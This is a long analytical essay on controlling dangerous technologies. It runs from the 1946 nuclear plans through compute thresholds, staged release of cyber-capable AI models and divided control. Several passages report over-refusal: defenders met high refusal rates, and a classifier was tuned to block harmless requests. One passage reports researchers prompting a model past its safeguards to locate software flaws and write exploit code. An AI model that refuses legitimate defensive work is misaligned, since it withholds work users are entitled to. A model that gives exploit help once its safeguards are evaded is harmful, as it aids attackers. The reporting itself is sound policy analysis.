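According to Wu, the commission sent the Security Council a report on 31 December 1946 that largely followed the American proposals. Ten members had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained, which accounts for all twelve members of the commission. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council had only eleven members at the time. Baruch resigned after the vote. The Council could not agree either and returned the matter to the commission in March 1947.

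A second report, in September 1947, was much more detailed. It proposed, for example, that the treaty itself set the principles for spreading plants among countries, because the choice affected world security too much to leave to the Authority. Ten members again voted in favour, Poland abstained and the Soviet Union voted against. The Council, busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, decided not to take up the report.

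In its third report, in May 1948, the commission declared an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in which the Council would have approved all three reports. The General Assembly backed the majority plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. Large majorities achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which was close to building its own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the commission's work in November.

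### Why they failed

Some critics at the time blamed Baruch's attack on the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council's rules were. The attack also gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the control body might decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and the Americans did not explore what that meant. But the veto was far from the only obstacle. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and his government refused to allow inspectors to be stationed permanently in the country.

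Wu puts more weight on how the Americans negotiated. In Wu's account, they acted as though the technical requirements their plan met would persuade everyone, and paid too little attention to what the Soviet government could accept. Oppenheimer made a related criticism in 1948. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory article (Summerscales, 2026), he accepted that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation. But he faulted the United States for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for calling for openness while guarding its own secrets.

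Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and his colleague James Conant had estimated three or four years, and the Soviets took four.

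Better diplomacy could not easily have solved the problem of inspection, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. The Soviets had grounds to fear an attack, since several American generals and writers in the late 1940s favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

The evidence mostly supports Zaidi and Dafoe. The Soviet Union objected to ownership, inspection and the order of the steps as well as to the loss of the veto, so conceding any one of these would probably not have been enough. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but that is a late recollection, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made agreement possible are also large, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military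 parity between the two powers.

### Lessons and the limits of the analogy

Zaidi and Dafoe are also struck that a powerful country seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the most destructive weapon. They think such radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacular and international politics is already in upheaval, as it was after the war. But support was fragile. Some officials backed international control only on terms that required little of the United States, and dropped it when the Soviets refused. Domestic politics also got in the way. Baruch got the job largely because conservatives in Congress found him acceptable, and the scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over who would run atomic energy at home.

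They warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. The failure therefore does not show that international control of a technology cannot work. They suggest learning instead from how the people involved formed their beliefs and reacted to one another.

They also list ways in which AI differs from the nuclear technology of the 1940s, most of which make AI harder to control. States ran nuclear development, whereas private companies lead in AI. Atomic energy had little economic use then, while businesses everywhere already use AI, so restrictions cost more. Uranium supplies and bomb tests are easier to monitor than AI development. AI systems are complex adaptive systems, unlike bombs and power plants, so accidents are probably harder to prevent. The dangers of AI are harder to picture, and the world has seen no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. Finally,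 they see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack.

Other differences might help. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about one another than they had in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. AI research is also much more public than nuclear research was then. This leaves less secret knowledge to negotiate over in stages, but it also means no single country has a monopoly it could offer to give up.

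### Which parts came back

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of the Authority. International inspection and the principle of restricting materials more than knowledge both returned. Satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling later let countries monitor some activities from a distance, which eased the old dispute over foreign inspectors.

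Governments did not revive the proposal for international ownership of the dangerous activities. Uranium proved more plentiful than the consultants had thought, so owning every mine was no longer realistic, and countries kept their own enrichment plants. Governments also dropped the strategic balance of plants and the idea of punishment without a veto, and disarmament became a distant aim.

The world adopted roughly the arrangement the consultants had rejected, with nations controlling the dangerous plants and inspectors checking on them. The consultants' fears were partly justified. Summerscales notes that some countries that received help with peaceful nuclear programs, including India and Pakistan, went on to build weapons. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than run power reactors. Inspection, together with alliances and other pressures, has worked better than the consultants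 expected.

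## Choosing which parts of a technology to control

The nuclear rules that followed the failure of the 1946 plans restrict enrichment, reprocessing and a few materials, but leave most nuclear science unrestricted. Anyone who wants partial control of another technology has to find something comparable to restrict, such as a physical input, a group of users, or something the finished product can do.

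### What makes a good chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that the dangerous use needs and that few parties supply. Restricting it works well only if other people can see where it goes and most harmless uses can do without it. If many harmless uses need the input, the restriction will disrupt them more than the public will accept.

Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium meet these conditions unusually well. Bombs need one or the other, few countries can make either, and inspectors can account for both by weight. Most power stations need neither, although a few countries recycle plutonium into reactor fuel and some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

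Enrichment plants are harder to control than the material. A plant that uses centrifuges can be small enough to hide. Iran began building two in secret; opposition exiles revealed one in 2002, and Western governments revealed the other in 2009. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent for a power station also takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Control of the chokepoint is only part of the reason there are so few nuclear states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) attributes much of the restraint to international norms, because few countries have built a bomb even though doing so has become easier over the decades.

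Synthetic DNA is a chokepoint for someone who wants a dangerous virus but has no sample of it. Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send. In 2002, scientists in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from mail-order pieces, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported doing the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. To screen an order, a company compares its sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Nearly all orders match nothing dangerous, so screening interferes very little with ordinary biology.

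A single careless supplier can defeat the screening of DNA orders. Much screening is voluntary, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A buyer can also split an order among companies so that none sees enough of it to be suspicious. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory may eventually replace suppliers, and the DNA would then go unscreened unless manufacturers built screening into the machines.

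AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, so Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on compute, which has a very narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, mostly to designs from the American firm NVIDIA. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, argues in Persuasion that outsiders can also easily find the largest data centres. He points out that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images. But such images don't show whether the chips inside a data centre are training a dangerous model or running a chatbot.

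Controls on AI chips interfere most with harmless uses, because businesses and scientists need the same chips for ordinary work. Governments have therefore used compute thresholds, which apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2025 California law uses 10^26. Such a rule exempts almost everyone, and officials can apply it without judging what each project is for. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect violations to take longer to detect under rules that try to separate good from bad uses of compute than under a ban on all uses above a set amount. Developers can still get around some simple limits. If a rule limits the size of a data centre, for example, they can train for longer on fewer chips or spread the work over several sites.

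Compute is also a chokepoint mainly for training models. Running a trained model takes far less compute, so a threshold on training compute does little to control a model whose weights are already public.

### Restricting users and abilities

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model and for what. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to do this with models that were very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The same skill helps a bank's security team and a criminal gang, so there is no physical input that only one of them needs.

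In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. It wanted to give defenders a head start. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), they could strengthen their code and share what they learned.

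Two months later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It has kept this arrangement, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

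OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI planned a general release but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Wider access for defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

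In these cases the company itself judged how dangerous its model was, wrote the rule that followed from that judgement and picked the users. Government bodies tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but they did not choose who could have the model. Anthropic could hold back only its own model, and within five months OpenAI had one that it considered critically dangerous.

The safeguards fail to stop some misuse and also block some legitimate work. On OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards back up those refusals, but a determined attacker can try many times. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates, and OpenAI responded with a more permissive model for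 users it had vetted.

### The Fable 5 restriction

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls now applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. No foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

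The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including the American defenders whom staged access was meant to help.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the restriction took a large product off the market while other models still had the same ability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail.

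Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The dispute was partly over what standard the government should apply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model impossible to trick, so recalling a model over any bypass would stop almost every release. It has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating bypasses.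 A bypass's rating on the draft scale depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily people can find the technique. A scale written by the companies could be too lenient, but officials need some agreed measure of severity to act on more than a single worrying example.

The episode also showed that a government can quickly enforce a restriction on a model that runs on a few companies' servers, which it could not do with an open-weight model.

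### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

Compute thresholds restrict the computing power used to train a model, but limits can also apply to its capabilities. OpenAI proposed such limits on 30 November 2026, in a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The company called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it shared their aims. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

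OpenAI would measure capability chiefly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the correct token at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

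An advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that the limit would still apply if a better algorithm let a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the operations. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop when they reach the limit. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model, while an inspector can see a large data centre from outside.

Perplexity scores also depend on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI published its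 own scores over time, but outsiders cannot verify them.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor the model reliably, because it has found more capable models harder to monitor. Pachocki had made a similar proposal in an essay eight days earlier. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The November proposal did not settle these points or give a number for any limit.

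OpenAI also didn't name anyone to enforce the limits. It wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it asked the leading AI companies for the commitment. It also had a commercial reason to want common rules. A News reported that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of having paused training of its most capable models in September. A company that stops alone does lose ground to its rivals, so this motive doesn't make the proposal wrong. But so far OpenAI has only invited others to agree on a limit, and nobody yet has the authority to impose one.

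### Who enforces a restriction, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare ways of governing a technology. Their main categories form a grid based on who enforces the rules and whether they intervene when people develop the technology, when it spreads to others or when people use it.

| Stage | Professions and companies enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
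| Development | Research guidelines, as for recombinant DNA after the Asilomar conference of 1975 | Technology caps, backed by domestic law and export controls | International verification |
| Spread | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation | International monopoly |
| Use | Voluntary standards | National standards, such as the EU's AI law | International regulation |

The people who most fear a technology tend to want to control it at the earliest stage, which leaves later chances to catch a mistake. Early control can also be easier when few people can build the technology but many could use it.

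They think voluntary control by scientists and companies can work when the experts agree and would gain little by defecting. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilard persuaded a colleague not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. Biologists accepted the Asilomar guidelines partly because these let research resume after a short moratorium. But professional disapproval does little to deter people who could gain large profits or a military advantage. National standards have more force, and a country can protect its citizens' privacy whatever its neighbours do. These standards work less well when countries are racing to develop a technology, because a strict country may fall behind a lax one.

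Emery-Xu and colleagues think the most feasible agreement among states on military uses of advanced AI is a model they call NPT+. It copies the bargain of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and adds norms for how the few powers that keep the technology may use it. Countries that agreed not to build powerful AI models might still use them over the internet without having the models' weights.

Their reasons are mostly about what powerful states will accept. NPT+ lets those states keep their advantage and does not require them to admit inspectors to their most secret projects. Goods that cross a border are easier to track than what a government does at home. Cheating matters less, because the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. States can also begin without universal consent, as the United States did with its controls on chip exports.

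Verified limits and an international monopoly both demand more of states than partial control does. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they already had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones would add little. The United States accepted limits on missile defences the same year, when such defences hardly worked, and withdrew once they looked more promising. An international monopoly, like the one proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, would need less intrusive inspection than verified limits, but states would have to trust whoever ran it.

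NPT+ would divide the world into haves and have-nots. A more basic weakness is that it reduces danger only if the members of the club stop taking risks to get ahead of one another. As Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out, extra warheads eventually stop being worth having, but more capable AI may always be useful. In that case the members will keep racing, and even a smaller number of racers may cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that it is too early to say which model would work best. NPT+ is worth trying first because it is feasible, but it may not be enough.

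### How partial control leaks and decays

The main objection to partial control is that it doesn't last. Smugglers get chips across borders, thieves can copy weights, and other developers reach the same result independently. Even without any of this, better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of compute to develop today and that this requirement falls threefold each year. In three years it will be 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit still set at 10^26 would then miss developers who reached the capability with as little as 4 per cent of the permitted compute.

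Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The plausible range was wide, from 5 to 14 months. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a halving every six months for computer vision. Small differences in the rate greatly change where the limit must be.

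| Years from now | Halves every 14 months | Falls threefold a year | Halves every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The cost of a training run also falls. One that costs $100 million today would cost about $3.7 million in three years at the threefold rate, or about $1.6 million if chips also gave a third more computing per dollar each year. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would bring more ordinary companies and universities under the rule, until it was no longer narrow enough to be acceptable.

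Whether to lower the limit depends on the danger. If the worry is that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, the limit has to fall as doing so takes fewer resources, because the pathogen will be just as deadly in three years. A limit meant to stop one developer from getting far ahead of everybody else can stay where it is, or even rise as the most advanced AI improves.

Open-weight models also limit how long staged access is useful, because restricting a closed model achieves little once an open-weight model has the same skill. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The lag in a particular skill, such as breaking into well-defended systems, may be longer than an average over many tests suggests.

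Political support for a restriction can also weaken. Companies want to sell the restricted goods, excluded countries want to buy them, and powerful states are tempted to make exceptions for their friends. After the Cold War, the Western powers replaced their strict export controls against the communist countries with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a restriction may take more work to maintain as the danger appears to shrink.

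### When delay is worth having

Supporters of partial control can accept most of this and reply that a temporary barrier is still useful if people use the time to prepare. That was the argument for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Suppose defenders need four months to find the important flaws in their software, fix them and install the repairs. If attackers get the same tool on the same day, the software is exposed for four months, but a three-month head start reduces that to one. The head start helps even though it is too short to finish the repairs, and defenders need another one each time a new model can find harder flaws.

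The reply fails if defenders cannot use the time. OpenAI notes that open-source code underpins an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of modern software, and that small teams with little time or money maintain many critical projects. A list of a thousand flaws is of limited use to a volunteer who can fix ten a month. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to help such defenders, and Anthropic has donated both money and access. Even then, hospitals and factories have to install the repairs, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes.

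It also fails if there is no defence to prepare, as with an easily made pathogen that has no vaccine. Delay then only postpones the harm, unless researchers invent a defence before the restriction stops working.

Finally, a limit can make a race worse while it is in force. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap on AI development could hold back the leaders while others catch up, leaving more competitors close to the next advance and more of them tempted to cheat or skip safety work. If companies and governments under the cap spend the delay preparing to race, they may be more dangerous when it ends than when it began.

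## Dividing control among independent holders

Whoever applies a restriction gains power from it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they chose who could use their most capable models. Dividing control among several independent holders limits this power. Political theorists have studied such division for more than two centuries, mostly in governments. Their theories rely on different mechanisms, each of which requires conditions that a new technology may not meet.

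### How holders restrain one another

In 1788, James Madison defended the US Constitution, which he had helped write, against the fear that one branch of government would absorb the others. He thought written limits would not be enough to prevent this. He argued in *Federalist No. 51* that officials would protect the powers of their own branch if their personal interests depended on those powers: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants influence has a reason to resist a president who bypasses the Senate, even if the senator cares little about liberty.

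Each branch also needs the means to resist the others. Madison argues in *Federalist 51* that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, they would be independent only in name. He also argues that the defence must match the danger, so he wanted to divide the legislature, which he expected to be the strongest branch, into separate houses.

Madison's mechanism fails when the holders share the same ambitions. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that members of Congress tend to side with their party rather than with Congress, so the branches check each other much less when one party controls both. Companies can similarly lose some of their independence when they share an investor. Microsoft, for example, has announced investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

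The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied systems with many decision-making centres, which they called polycentric. Reformers in the 1950s often wanted to merge the dozens of overlapping local governments in an American metropolitan area. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that the overlap could be useful. Residents could compare services, towns could buy services from one another, and larger bodies could handle whatever was too big for a town. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested part of this argument on police forces. They found that small and medium-sized forces generally patrolled at least as well as large ones in similar neighbourhoods, although crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale.

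In a polycentric system, people restrain those in power largely by comparing them with others and by leaving. Voters who see that the next town has better police can demand changes or move. Elinor Ostrom, who received a Nobel prize in 2009 for her research on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, identified further conditions. Communities that managed a resource well usually had clear boundaries, monitored one another, punished repeat offences more heavily than first ones and had a cheap way to settle disputes. Learning by comparison also requires mistakes to stay fairly local. Other towns can learn from a bad police force because it mainly harms its own town, but they could not learn in time from a mistake that destroyed them too.

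In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to divide power that applies even when nobody abuses it. He defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account, whether or not it ever does so. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. By this definition, a company that could cut off its customers' access to an essential AI system would dominate them, even if it treated them well.

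Pettit considers two remedies for domination. People can have enough power of their own to resist interference, or a constitution can prevent others from interfering arbitrarily. He relies mainly on the constitution, but the state that enforces it could also dominate people, so he wants to divide officials' powers and let citizens contest their decisions. Having five AI companies instead of one therefore reduces domination only if customers can switch between them. A hospital that has built its records around one system may be unable to switch. People who are not customers need to be able to object through courts or elections.

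In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy, in which independent powers can attack one another, and hierarchy, in which one power can oppress everyone. In his republican security theory, he recommends an arrangement whose members bind one another while keeping enough strength to resist the centre. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up separate foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the federal army was small.

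The more damage the members can do to one another, and the faster they can do it, the more tightly they must bind themselves. Deudney thinks states could survive anarchy when armies moved slowly, but that nuclear missiles make it intolerably dangerous. He proposes that states restrain one another through deep arms control, since a world government with its own nuclear weapons would only replace the danger of anarchy with that of hierarchy.

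Deudney and Singh extended republican security theory to superintelligence in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024). Under this theory, having several superintelligence projects does not in itself make them safe. If each holder could destroy the others within hours, the result would be extreme anarchy, while a single holder would create extreme hierarchy. Multiple holders would need limits that each could check and enough independent strength to resist whoever enforced those limits. Some strategists would deter states from seeking dominance with the threat of sabotage, which Katzke and Futerman count among the dangers of a race. In Deudney's terms, this is still anarchy, and it works only as long as each state can detect a rival's project in time and stop it without starting a larger war.

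### Competing developers, overlapping regulators and public AI

Several companies already develop the most capable AI models, but nobody designed that arrangement, and one of them could pull far ahead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), another rough research note, suggests ways to prevent this. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best. Selling weights would limit the lead, but it would also put powerful models on more companies' servers, and a thief would need to break into only one of them.

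Regulators can overlap too. Two federal agencies and the state attorneys general all enforce American competition law, so a company that wins over one may still face the others. AI rules have developed in a partly polycentric way. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and the frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This voluntary rule spread because others could see and copy it, and a weakened rule can spread in the same way.

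Another proposal is publicly owned AI. Some legal scholars and campaigners want governments to finance a "public option" to compete with commercial models. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, code and training data. A public developer doesn't need to make a profit, and it gives people an alternative if they dislike a company's terms. But Apertus was much less capable than the leading commercial models, so it could replace them only for less demanding tasks. A state that owned a leading model and also regulated all the others would concentrate control.

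### One AGI project or several

Forethought examines whether Western countries should merge their AGI development into a single project. A merger would leave the project with no Western rivals, which might allow more time for safety work. But the gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race among separate companies without a merger. Separate companies also compete to look responsible, for instance by publishing safety research or scrutinising one another's systems.

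The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a single Western project might be bureaucratic and slow. If leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it politically difficult to pause, however large their lead.

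Centralisation involves a similar trade-off for security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from government security services, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and sooner. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China.

The difference in power is clearer. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public, whereas a company with rivals loses customers if it withholds its best products. It would work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, and the people in charge might find it easier to train a system that was secretly loyal to them. A charter could require audits and public access,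 but the project could abandon its charter once it was powerful enough. Madison distrusted written limits for much the same reason.

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but it is very unsure. It would change its mind if governments could secure one project but not several, if they could not regulate a race among companies, or if China would not speed up in response. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many other estimates. Someone with a higher estimate has more reason to accept concentrated power, because each extra project may be another chance of catastrophe, or in Bostrom's terms another draw from the urn. That reasoning assumes that a single project really would be more careful.

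Forethought also does not think that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

Some arrangements combine central and divided control. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, while many companies adapt and sell its models. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought thinks that whether an arrangement is a good version of its kind matters more than whether it has one project or several.

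### Central or fragmented institutions

The institutions that govern AI can be centralised or fragmented, regardless of how many developers there are. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the two in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body may have enough authority to influence powerful states. It also saves effort, which matters to small countries that cannot send experts to a dozen separate forums. With only one forum, governments cannot choose the one with the weakest rules.

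But a central body can take many years to set up and may then adapt too slowly. If it fails, no other body is there to take over. It may also have to choose between strict rules that powerful countries reject, as happened with the Baruch Plan, and weak rules that everyone can accept. Separate bodies can start sooner and specialise, and sometimes they coordinate well without a central authority, as the Ostroms would expect. At other times their rules conflict and leave gaps.

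Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether the separate institutions organise themselves or prove inadequate. This is sensible as long as mistakes can reveal the problem without causing a disaster, but harder to defend if the first clear sign of inadequacy could be a catastrophe.

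### The unilateralist's curse

Dividing control can cause harm even if every holder means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member judges whether the action would do more good than harm, and is sometimes wrong. Because it takes only one member to act, the most optimistic member determines what happens, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

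If each of *N* actors can act alone and has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five actors and a 10 per cent chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. If the five instead vote and all obey the majority, the action goes ahead only if at least three are wrong, which has a probability of 10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5, or about 0.9 per cent. At this error rate, a larger group increases the risk when anyone can act alone but reduces it under majority voting.

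| Actors | Chance of harm if any one can act | Chance of harm under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |
| 15 | 79% | 0.003% |

These figures assume that the actors err independently. If all five trusted the same faulty safety test, they would all be wrong, and the chance of harm would be 10 per cent with or without a vote. If half of each actor's 10 per cent chance of error came from a mistake that all five shared, the chance that someone acts would fall from 41 to about 28 per cent, but the chance that the majority is wrong would rise from 0.9 to about 5 per cent. AI developers read the same research, hire from one another and use many of the same tests, so a vote among them would probably protect less than the table suggests.

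A vote among those able to act is also flawed because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to take it. For example, a vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who chose not to start an AI company because they thought AI was too dangerous.

Actors who cannot hold a vote can still weaken the unilateralist's curse by being more cautious. A careful bidder at an auction offers less than her own estimate of an object's value, because if she wins, she probably overestimated it. In one version of the model, an actor with three equally well-informed peers should act only if the estimated benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates, not merely above zero. The reverse applies to vetoes, because if any one member can block a good action, the most pessimistic judgement decides.

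Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them probably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage independent action, so another rule against it would mostly slow progress.

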